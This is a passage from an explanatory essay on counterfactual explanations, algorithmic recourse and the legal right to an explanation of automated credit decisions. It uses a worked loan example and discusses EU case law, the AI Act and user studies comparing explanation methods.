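| Debt of about €6,667 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3.5 years in the job | 0.83 | 2.5 |

The nearest change therefore depends on the other applicants, as the nearest case does. The program would pick time in the job for the first group and income for the second.

The value of *λ* also affects how close the program gets to the target score. In the first group, with *λ* at 0.1, the program would stop at a score of about 9.2, because going further would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty. With *λ* at 10, it would get within a hundredth of a point of the target. In practice, the program raises *λ* until the score is close enough. It also starts from several random points because a search can get stuck. The different end points can serve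 as alternative explanations.

Adding up absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged. With squared differences in the formula's own units, the program would instead have Anna earn €3,571 more, owe €5,357 less and stay in her job for another nine weeks. Wachter and colleagues got worse results from unscaled squares with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. The program set race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the program produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6. With the scaled absolute distance and the same restriction on race, it changed only the exam score for three students, and the exam score and race for the two Black students.

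### Who picks the change

Wachter and colleagues think that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than just the nearest one, which may involve something the person can't change. But Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that whoever selects the features gains power over the applicant. For example, since most lenders also set an interest rate, a lender could tell Anna what would qualify her for an expensive loan and leave out the different changes that would qualify her for a cheap one.

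Giving her more options, or a tool for trying out changes, would reduce this power, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it would eventually reveal the model. Anna could work out her lender's model very quickly. If she knows the rule is linear, the three single changes would let her predict the decision for anyone, much as a full set of feature weights would. A lender that wants to keep its formula secret therefore has a reason to tell her only one of the changes.

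A single counterfactual is also easy to misread as a requirement. An income of €42,500 would be sufficient for the loan if nothing else changed, but it isn't necessary, because Anna could pay off debt instead. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats necessary and sufficient reasons as the two basic forms of counterfactual explanation, and shows that nearly all existing methods belong to one family, which produces sufficient reasons for individual decisions. An applicant who reads "If you had earned €42,500" as "You must earn €42,500" is therefore mistaking a sufficient reason for a necessary one, which these methods mostly don't provide.

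### Why a change of input is not advice

Suppose Anna relies on the letter and finds a job that pays €42,500. Her time in the job falls to zero, so her score is 17 − 9 + 0 = 8 and the lender refuses her again. To get the loan right after changing jobs, she would need €47,500, which gives 19 − 9 + 0 = 10. If she stayed in her current job and got a raise after another year, €37,500 would be enough, since 15 − 9 + 4 = 10. The statement about €42,500 is true, but that income is too low for the first plan and higher than necessary for the second.

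Barocas and colleagues use nearly the same case. They also note that people who receive an explanation that mentions only some features are not warned about the others. If the letter mentions only income, Anna may not know that the lender also considers how long she has been in her job.

Researchers call the ability to get a different decision *recourse*. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it for a fixed model and count only changes to features that a person can act on. They look for the action *a* that solves

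minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

where *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to someone with features *x*. This set leaves out changes to features such as age, and allows some features to change in one direction only, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The program can list several solutions in what Ustun and colleagues call a *flipset*. Their invented example offers a refused applicant three options: cut five credit cards to three, reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

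If the problem has no solution, the program proves it, so a developer can find the people whom a model will reject whatever they do. Even a simple model can exclude people this way. Suppose a lender requires applicants to pass all of ten yes/no tests, and one of the tests concerns something they can't change. Everyone who fails that test is permanently excluded, yet Ustun and colleagues show that such a rule can be the most accurate one possible. Recourse may also exist only in theory, for instance if someone who earns $50,000 would have to earn $1 million to be approved.

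Their formula adds the action to the person's features and assumes that nothing else moves. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, drop that assumption. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which makes $200,000. A standard counterfactual would ask for a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this population save 30% of their salary. The program then works in three steps:

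1. It finds the part of the balance that salary doesn't account for, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. It changes the salary, say to $85,000.
3. It recalculates the balance as 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The raise in the standard counterfactual was two and a half times as large. A counterfactual can also recommend a change that is too small. For example, a rice grower who follows a recommendation for more altitude and moves a paddy uphill also makes it colder, and may get no better yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual reliably produces the features it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others.

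Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model had classed as risky, the standard method recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 people, the standard recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on causal equations that the researchers fitted to the data and on their own measure of effort, so they show how much effort the method can save if those assumptions hold. The method didn't yet cover cases like Anna's new job, where a single action changes two features at once. Karimi and colleagues leave these for later work.

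An accurate causal model is difficult to build. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, although a program given only which features influence which can find actions that will probably succeed. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates explanations from recommendations because they need different levels of causal knowledge. The lender needs only its formula to tell Anna that €42,500 would have been enough, but to recommend that she look for a better-paid job, it has to know how taking one would affect her other figures.

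Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They consider accurate ones extremely hard to build and to explain to ordinary people, and they wanted counterfactuals to help people check the data for mistakes. Suppose Anna has been in her job for four years, but a clerk typed "1". A letter stating that three and a half years would have been enough shows her that she was refused the loan because of this error. Correcting it changes nothing else about her, so it is right here to assume that her other features stay the same. Karimi and colleagues think such methods should be called contrastive, since they ignore how the world would respond to a change. That would avoid one confusion, but the word would no longer distinguish explanations that depend on a foil.

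Even a perfect causal model wouldn't include Anna's other aims. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants a new job for its health insurance and is unlikely to stay in the current one just because a lender recommends it. To give Anna advice that suited her life, the lender would have to learn about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because an explanation meant to give her more control would require her to give up privacy. The lender could avoid most of the problem by presenting the changes it lists as facts about the formula and letting her decide what to do about them.

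### Quirks, retraining and unfair rules

A search for the smallest change that would alter a decision can find a very odd one. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, note that finding a counterfactual is formally the same problem as finding an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The two differ only in motive, since an attacker wants a change that nobody will notice and an applicant wants one that is easy to make. With images, changes too faint for people to see can make a model put a picture in an entirely different class. A neural network for loans might similarly accept Anna at an income of €30,400 but not at €30,300 or €30,500. "With €30,400 you would have got the loan" would then be true of the model but wouldn't help anyone understand how it makes decisions.

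Wachter and colleagues reply that the usual attacks make tiny changes to many features, whereas their distance measure favours changing only a few. They also want the altered case to be realistic, but concede that nobody yet knows how to ensure this reliably for images. For loans, a program can limit its search to combinations of features that many real applicants have. That makes the advice safer, but it could hide a quirk that would have given Anna good grounds to contest the decision.

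A counterfactual can also be wrong because it comes from a surrogate. For decision trees, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada find the nearest counterfactual exactly, by finding the closest point in each leaf with the desired decision and choosing the closest of these. Applied to the small tree that refuses anyone who owes more than €10,000 and earns under €40,000, this method would give Anna a debt of €10,000 or an income of €40,000. The tree correctly predicts that the lender refuses Anna, but neither change would get her the loan. The lender's formula gives her 8 points with the smaller debt and 9 with the higher income, and both scores lead to refusal.

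A counterfactual explanation can also go out of date. Suppose Anna waits two and a half years, and meanwhile the lender raises its cut-off to 12. When she reapplies with 10 points, the lender refuses her again. Barocas and colleagues observe that lenders routinely retrain their models, for instance after a recession or because borrowers have changed their behaviour, perhaps in response to earlier explanations. They report that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. Barocas and colleagues don't take a side. A promise would protect Anna, but it could oblige the lender to make loans that it now expects to lose money on. It would also have to list everything that must stay the same, because Anna could reach three and a half years in her job but take on more debt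 in the meantime. An expiry date would limit the lender's risk, but a short one wouldn't help someone who needs years to qualify.

Progress towards the target may not help either if the model isn't monotonic. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would miss the favoured range. This can't happen with a monotonic formula like the one Anna's lender uses.

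None of this helps Anna judge whether the rule is fair. A counterfactual can even hide the most objectionable part of a rule. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but takes five points off every woman's score. Anna now scores 0, and the lender can truthfully write, "With an income of €55,000 you would have got the loan." A man with her debts and time in the job would need only €42,500, but her letter doesn't mention sex. Barocas and colleagues worry that, because counterfactual methods select whatever is easiest to change, they may leave out characteristics such as race and lead people to believe that the outcome was within their control.

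Wachter and colleagues agree that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows, with the distances they use, that the decision depended on race, as it did for the two Black law students, one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explaining individual decisions. A well-chosen foil could expose the five-point penalty, since a man with Dev's figures would score 11 and a woman with the same figures would score 6. An auditor could search the lender's files for such a pair, but Anna can't.

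## What the law accepts as an explanation

European law lets Anna ask how the lender used her own data, though it doesn't let her search the lender's files either. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has special rules for decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) lets the affected person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

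Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. It mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, part of its non-binding preamble. Article 22(3), which is binding, gives people the right to have a human step in, to express their view and to contest the decision. Some scholars concluded that companies owed people only limited information. Others replied that nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into their own laws. Some courts elsewhere required less. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which held that companies need only disclose how heavily each factor counts across all cases, not how it affected the person who asked.

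### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her a score and said it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data.

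An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little for her to understand her score. The agency sent her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK therefore went to court to have the ruling enforced. The score that the agency had sent her indicated very good credit standing, so it couldn't explain a refusal under any definition of explanation.

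The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data got the same value, such as bands of age

Under this list, Anna would get her lender's whole formula and her own trace. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

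The Court of Justice set a different standard, finding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the automated process works and the result. The table matches its main rulings to forms of explanation.

| What the Court held | Form of explanation | What follows for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Any form, if it is faithful | The lender can't blame her refusal on renting |
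| The right covers the process and its result | Global and local explanations together | The general importance of debt is not enough |
| A complex formula alone is not enough | The model itself | The lender can't just send her the parameters of a neural network |
| A detailed description of every step is not enough | A complete trace | A log of every calculation won't do |
| People must be able to understand which of their data the company used | What the Explanation Ontology calls a data explanation | The lender has to name income, debt and years in the job |
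| A court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result | A counterfactual | "With an income of €42,500 you would have got the loan" might do |

The Court rejected formulas and full descriptions because they are not concise and intelligible enough, not because of what they contain. Anna's three-term formula or five-line trace would probably pass with a sentence or two of explanation. A formula or trace of a neural network would fail, and the Court added that a complicated model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The ruling doesn't forbid a lender from using a model nobody can follow, but the lender will find it harder to explain.

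The remark about different data is the most specific guidance in the judgment but also the least binding, because the Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. A single counterfactual might also fall short of the other rulings. A letter that mentions only an income of €42,500 omits the lender's use of Anna's debt and time in the job, and it describes no principle. The lender would be safer giving one change for each feature, or a limit such as "With your income and time in the job, we would have accepted any debt up to about €6,700." Feature weights seem a poorer fit. They identify the data the lender used, but for a complex model they may not show how a change in those data would affect the decision.

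The Court also held that the agency must explain the difference between the result it had communicated to CK and the one it had apparently used. Why the two results differ is a contrastive question, which in Miller's terms is bi-factual because both results exist.

The Vienna court had worried that a company could send false information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's view that CK must be able to verify the answer herself, and left part of the checking to data protection authorities and courts. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to one of these bodies, which decides how much of it the person may see. Austria could no longer apply its general rule denying people access where it would compromise a trade secret. So a judge might see the lender's exact formula, or the files of Ben and Fay, even if Anna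 doesn't.

### How other laws word the duty

A lender in Europe may also have to comply with two newer laws, and American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Software alone made a decision with significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the consequences |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation based a decision with significant effects on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
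| Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18(8) | A lender's assessment of a consumer involved automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| Regulation B (United States) | A lender refused credit, with or without software | The specific, principal reasons |

The conditions for these duties matter as much as their wording. If a loan officer had really weighed up Anna's case, the lender could argue that software had not decided alone, and that Article 15(1)(h) did not apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski reports, an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The argument would hardly matter under the Consumer Credit Directive,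 where automated processing only has to be involved for the duties to apply.

Górski finds the directive's content "anything but clear" because it doesn't define the logic, significance or effects that a lender must explain. He suggests interpreting it using the GDPR, which has similar language. If that is right, the rulings in CK's case also indicate what Anna could demand under the directive.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers the system's role and "the main elements of the decision", but doesn't mention logic. A lender could describe the system's role in one sentence ("Our software scored your application and nobody reviewed the result"), and the "main elements" could mean the features that counted most, the cut-off or merely the outcome. *The Right to Explanation*, a legal article critical of Article 86, questions how enforceable it is. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't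 already provide the same right. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but Górski concludes that borrowers have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 86 will probably matter more to someone like a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used a ranking program. The GDPR's rule may not cover that applicant, since a human made the final decision.

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. An employer might still object that the rules for classing a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and that nobody can claim a right that depends on those rules until they take effect.

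Under Regulation B, an American lender can't just tell Anna that she fell short of the required score. It has to name specific factors, so her explanation would resemble the top of a list of feature weights, without the numbers or the comparison group. She wouldn't learn the procedure or what change would have helped. But she would be entitled to reasons even if a person had made the decision.

In guidance from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the withdrawal did not change Regulation B. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, went further. It required disclosure of the principal reasons for an adverse decision and of how, and how much, an AI system had contributed to it.

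### Whether existing methods are good enough

*How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) compares explanation methods with what several areas of European and German law require, including the GDPR, product safety, liability and the duty of company managers to check whether advice is plausible. It concludes that existing methods fall short, especially on correctness, and that each area requires different properties. A court deciding whether a defective product injured someone, for example, may need far more detail than Anna could use. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) maps five technical and five legal requirements for explanations.

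Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to quantify the gap in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and combined the scores according to what each article of the AI Act requires. Scores for three of the properties are shown here, including those for DiCE, a program that finds several different counterfactuals.

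| Method | Names only features that mattered | Leaves out none that mattered | Stays the same for similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These scores are rough judgments. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised each one after consulting the literature. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The top marks for SHAP look generous. They apply to exactly calculated values, but even those can give weight to a feature that the model ignores, such as renting. The mark for stability is also hard to reconcile with Hwang and colleagues' finding that rankings changed from run to run.

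DiCE's low mark would matter in practice because the Court of Justice suggested using counterfactuals as explanations. If the lender runs such a program twice on Anna's application, the advice may be to pay off debt the first time and to earn more the second. Both statements could be true, so instability doesn't make a counterfactual false. But two applicants with almost the same figures could get very different letters, and the lender could keep running the program until it produced a convenient explanation.

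### What legal experts made of real explanations

State and colleagues showed the output of such methods to legal experts. They invented a bank that used a random forest to assess applicants, trained the model on real German credit data, and contacted about thirty GDPR experts. Nine filled in a questionnaire in the role of the bank's in-house lawyer, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews.

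Every expert saw a SHAP chart of how the model generally used its features, along with two of three local explanations. The first was a SHAP chart for the individual applicant. The second, from DiCE, was a table of two altered applications that the model would have accepted. The third, from a program called LORE, gave one rule that covered the refusal and another that would have led to approval. Each expert judged these explanations for two applicants, one whom the model had correctly rated as a high risk and one whom it had rated wrongly.

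The experts did not find any of the methods clearly compliant with the GDPR. They were most critical of the general chart. One wrote that users would need "additional training" to interpret it, and another couldn't see how an applicant could use it to argue that she was creditworthy. Yet the chart showed the importance of each factor across all cases, which is roughly what the Amsterdam appeal court had considered sufficient.

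The experts were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP chart would help someone contest a decision. A small majority thought the altered applications would, though most considered them too hard for an average customer and unsuitable for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that this explanation seemed "great to make a customer happy" but was no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. The letter to Anna from the lender that takes five points off every woman's score has the same weakness. One expert called the rules from LORE "hardly helpful", while another called them "fairly intelligible". These judgments differed little between cases where the model had been right about the applicant and cases where it had been wrong.

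Only six experts judged the altered applications and only four judged the rules, so a "small majority" may be one person. The experts were also reacting to charts and tables with little text, and several asked for plain sentences. A lender could make the same information much easier for customers, for example by writing "With a debt of €5,000 you would have got the loan." Better wording would not fix the problem with discrimination, because the table itself lacks the necessary information.

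In two of the interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification. One said that these explanations mostly don't contain the arguments a person would want to make.

### Are people owed a justification?

Górski reaches a similar conclusion using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery* (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the *context of justification* (the reasons that support it). In his view, explanation methods describe the first, for developers, while consumers mostly need the second.

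Górski compares a bank that buys scores from an agency to a judge who hears an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a judgment merely by noting that an expert gave an opinion. He thinks a bank similarly shouldn't be able to justify a decision merely by pointing to a score. He mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which officials relied on opaque risk scores because the "computer said so", and the scores contributed to discrimination against families.

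Regulators have moved towards this position. The European Data Protection Board endorses guidelines on automated decisions that advise companies to state why they consider each category of data relevant. Such a statement gives a reason for the rule rather than a description of it. The Court of Justice cited the guidelines in CK's case but did not make that advice a requirement. Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification when a decision involves automated processing.

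Suppose Anna's lender wrote, "You owe half your yearly income, and we may lend only to people who are likely to repay. In our records, people with debts like yours default more than twice as often as other borrowers." She could dispute each step. The debt might be an interest-free loan from her parents, for example, or the records might come from a recession. She can't dispute the weight of −6 in the same way, and Górski's case is strong on this point.

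It is weaker on how to ensure that such a letter truthfully explains the decision. He suggests that language models could write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods. He warns that they can state falsehoods, and he is working on a layer of logical rules from experts to support them. But a model used to justify refusals could probably generate plausible reasons for refusing almost any applicant. If those reasons had played no part in the decision, the letter would not meet the Court of Justice's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied".

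The comparison with judges doesn't remove this difficulty. If people learn that a judge took a bribe, the quality of the written argument no longer reassures them. Once someone suspects an improper influence, how the decision was made matters again. Despite the title of his paper, Górski wants the right to an explanation to cover technical explanations as well as justifications, which is much easier to defend than abolishing the technical ones.

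*An uninterpretable right* is more pessimistic, arguing that legal explanations presuppose a justification and that counterfactual and contrastive methods can't turn a statistical inference into a legitimate reason. For example, Anna learns from the €42,500 figure where the lender set the threshold, but not why it was entitled to set it there.

### Contesting a decision without knowing how it came about

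One expert in the study by State and colleagues wrote that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Whether this is true depends on the complaint.

If a clerk entered Anna's time in the job as "1" instead of "4", she needs only a copy of her data to find the mistake. The Court of Justice noted that the GDPR provides for this separately from the right to an explanation. She can have the figure corrected and ask for a new decision without learning that each year is worth two points. She can also ask a human reviewer to reconsider, and mention that she will soon inherit enough money to clear her debts. But without an explanation, she would have to guess which facts to raise. If she didn't know that the lender values stability, she might never mention that she spent ten years in her previous job. In CK's case, the Vienna court could tell that something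 was wrong without knowing how the agency had calculated her score, because a very good rating was obviously inconsistent with a refusal.

A justification by itself, however, may not reveal discrimination. The lender that takes five points off women's scores could send Anna a letter that truthfully mentions her debts and gives good reasons for caution about people who owe so much. Her data are correct, and nothing in the letter gives her a reason to complain. The justification could even make matters worse, because it would look complete.

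If she instead thinks the rule is unreasonable, she needs the lender's justification for it. Even if she knows the whole formula and can calculate anyone's score, she can't show that six points is too harsh a deduction unless the lender reveals the evidence from its past loans.

The Court wrote that if people could not understand the reasons for a decision before they contested it, their rights would not serve their purpose "in full". The phrase "in full" allows for the complaints that need no explanation. But the lender can't know in advance which complaint Anna has, and she may not know either until she has read the lender's answer.

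## Whether one definition could cover every form

A lender that doesn't know what Anna wants an explanation for could still write her a good letter if all good explanations met a single standard. Many researchers doubt that they could. The argument against a single definition has three premises:

1. People want explanations for different purposes. Anna may want to contest her refusal or to get a loan next year, a developer may want to repair the model, and a loan officer has to decide whether to rely on it.
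2. No form of explanation serves all these purposes.
3. A useful definition has to separate good explanations from bad ones.

If all this is true, any definition seems bound either to exclude explanations that somebody needs or to include useless ones.

Hardly anyone disputes that explanations serve different purposes. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) divides recipients into developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients and customers. Even within the last group, people may want to understand a decision, contest it or build trust in it. The paper recommends counterfactuals for every group except developers, and methods that trace a neural network's internal circuits for developers only. These recommendations are advice for designers rather than experimental findings.

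The demand that a definition separate good explanations from bad ones is easier to reject. A badly built bridge is still a bridge, and the NIST definition deliberately includes bad explanations. People would still have to argue about what makes an explanation good, and whether there is one answer depends largely on whether different purposes need different forms of explanation.

### Experiments that compare forms

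Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain to judge hypothetical cases in which a computer had made an unwelcome decision, such as refusing someone a loan or a promotion. The explanations for these decisions took four forms: feature weights, changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation. Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

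The form of explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several. In one online study, 325 participants each saw 12 cases, either all with the same form of explanation or all with none, and the form made little difference to most ratings. In another, 65 participants saw one person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which used a different form. Explanations based on similar cases did worst, especially compared with the list of changes. In interviews, one person objected that a past employee's poor performance didn't mean that this one would perform badly. Another complained that the statistics contained "no information you can do anything with". Anna gets one letter from one lender, so her position is closer to that of the participants in the first study.

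These ratings don't show which form is best, because an explanation that makes an unfair decision look fair is a bad one. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations help people notice unfairness. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on the Broward County reoffending data and had a program generate the same four forms of explanation. The model used race, and in 23 of about 1,000 test cases, changing only the person's race changed the prediction. Each of 160 online workers rated the fairness of six predictions, including two from those 23 cases.

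The workers rated those two as less fair. The gap was wider with explanations of the individual case (the list of changes or similar cases) than with explanations of the model in general (feature weights or statistics). The evidence is modest, since only the difference between the list of changes and the feature weights was statistically significant. The list included the explicit statement that a man called Nolan would have had a different prediction if he had been white, but this lowered ratings only among people who already thought it wrong to use race. About a third of the workers considered race a fair or neutral factor.

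The researchers had deliberately picked many cases in which race was decisive. In ordinary use, about 98% of defendants would get a list of changes that didn't mention race, whereas the feature weights would show everyone that the model used it. So the list would be more useful to a defendant in Nolan's position and the weights to an auditor checking the whole model, which fits the premise that different purposes need different forms.

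Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether people could predict a model's outputs, which matters for repairing a model or relying on it. They collected 2,166 answers from students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative. In one test, students studied examples and predicted the outputs for new cases, then predicted again after studying the same examples with explanations. In the other, they saw a case with its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

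The table shows how many percentage points each form added to the students' accuracy. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Form | Census data | Film reviews | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
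| All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 figures are statistically significant, LIME's 11.3 and the 9.5 for prototypes, and about one in 20 would be by chance alone. The margins of error are roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study can't reliably rank the forms. It also casts doubt on the success of anchors in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who let students answer "I don't know". Hase and Bansal made their students answer every time and found no clear benefit. One anchor for a positive film review was the single word "bittersweet", which didn't help students predict the output for a version that said "teary" instead.

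*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations that gave rules with explanations that gave similar cases. Healthy people imagined that they had diabetes and that a program advised them on insulin. A rule might state that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The similar-case explanation described two past days, one when the same advice had proved correct and one when different advice had. A control group got no explanation.

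In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor that decided the program's advice, but neither form made people significantly better at predicting the advice itself. People who had seen rules also felt that they understood the program better, although across all participants this feeling was almost unrelated to how well they predicted. In a second experiment, another 45 people used a program that was wrong a third of the time. Both forms led people to follow its advice more often, without making their own decisions significantly more accurate. A loan officer who has to decide when to rely on a model needs an explanation that makes those decisions more accurate, rather than one that only increases reliance.

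Asking people which form they prefer doesn't settle the matter either. In interviews for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), clinicians tended to prefer feature weights. They needed more time for counterfactuals, which could give them deeper insight, and valued rules for high-stakes decisions. Bhattacharya and Stiglic found in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) that healthcare experts preferred "data-centric" explanations to both feature weights and examples. These explanations combined an account of one patient with a general overview. The nine legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted in 2025 had no clear favourite. In any case, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they had rated highly. Students rated the combination of all four forms among the best, but it brought no clear improvement in their predictions.

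The four experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and some of their results are more relevant today than others. The logistic regression that Dodge and colleagues used is still standard in retail lending. The finding that explanations persuade people even when the advice is wrong also seems to hold for newer systems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations from language models make users rely more on the models' answers, whether right or wrong. The results on film reviews are the least useful now because they concern a small network that got about one review in five wrong. None of the experiments let people ask follow-up questions, as they can with a chatbot.

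No form of explanation did best on every measure, but the experiments are too small to rule out that one could. They also didn't test important purposes, such as finding an error in an application or changing something and applying again. The contents of the forms are better evidence that no single form is enough. "With an income of €42,500 you would have got the loan" doesn't reveal that a clerk mistyped Anna's time in the job, and no sentence about Anna alone can show a developer whether the model works for other people.

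### One definition with blanks to fill in

A single definition might work even if no form of explanation serves every purpose, because the definition could refer to the recipient and the purpose. Similarly, "a shoe that fits" has one meaning even though people need different shoes, because the definition refers to the wearer's foot.

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) propose a general definition of explainability. They define it as reasoning that is applied to "transparent insights" into a system and leads a chosen group to understand. People interpret these insights in a particular context, using what they already know. Sokol and Flach distinguish explainability from transparency, which need not lead to understanding. They illustrate the difference with decision trees, since a person might understand a small tree but get lost in a huge one, although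 both show every step.

For a lender, a definition with blanks might read:

Information counts as an explanation of a decision, for a given recipient and purpose, if it is true of how the model reached or would reach that decision and it helps the recipient pursue that purpose.

The statement "Three and a half years in the job would have been enough" passes if *R* is Anna, *P* is finding mistakes in her file, and she has in fact been in her job for four years. It fails if *R* is a developer who wants to know whether the weight of −6 is too harsh.

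*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) replaces explanation with understanding as the field's goal. Páez sees no reason to expect one method to suit everybody, since a doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't supposed to become a computer scientist. He would also relax the requirement of truth. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez thinks a simple model can similarly help people understand an opaque one.

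That is risky for Anna. The small surrogate tree for her lender is easy to understand, but paying her debt down to the tree's limit of €10,000 wouldn't get her the loan. Páez mentions philosophers who allow some falsehood as long as the central claims are true. On that view the tree would fail as an explanation for Anna, because the debt limit is the claim she would act on.

A harder problem is who fills in the blanks. If the lender may set *P* to "feel satisfied with our service", then "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria" could count as an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) defends a definition that depends on the audience, but raises the question of how to keep it "reasonably non-subjective". Páez has argued elsewhere that pragmatic theories such as van Fraassen's lack any objectivity.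 A legislator or court can solve part of the problem by choosing the purpose. The Court of Justice did something like this in CK's case when it tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. The lender then can't substitute its own purpose, but someone still has to decide how much an ordinary applicant should be able to do with the letter.

### Leaving the word undefined

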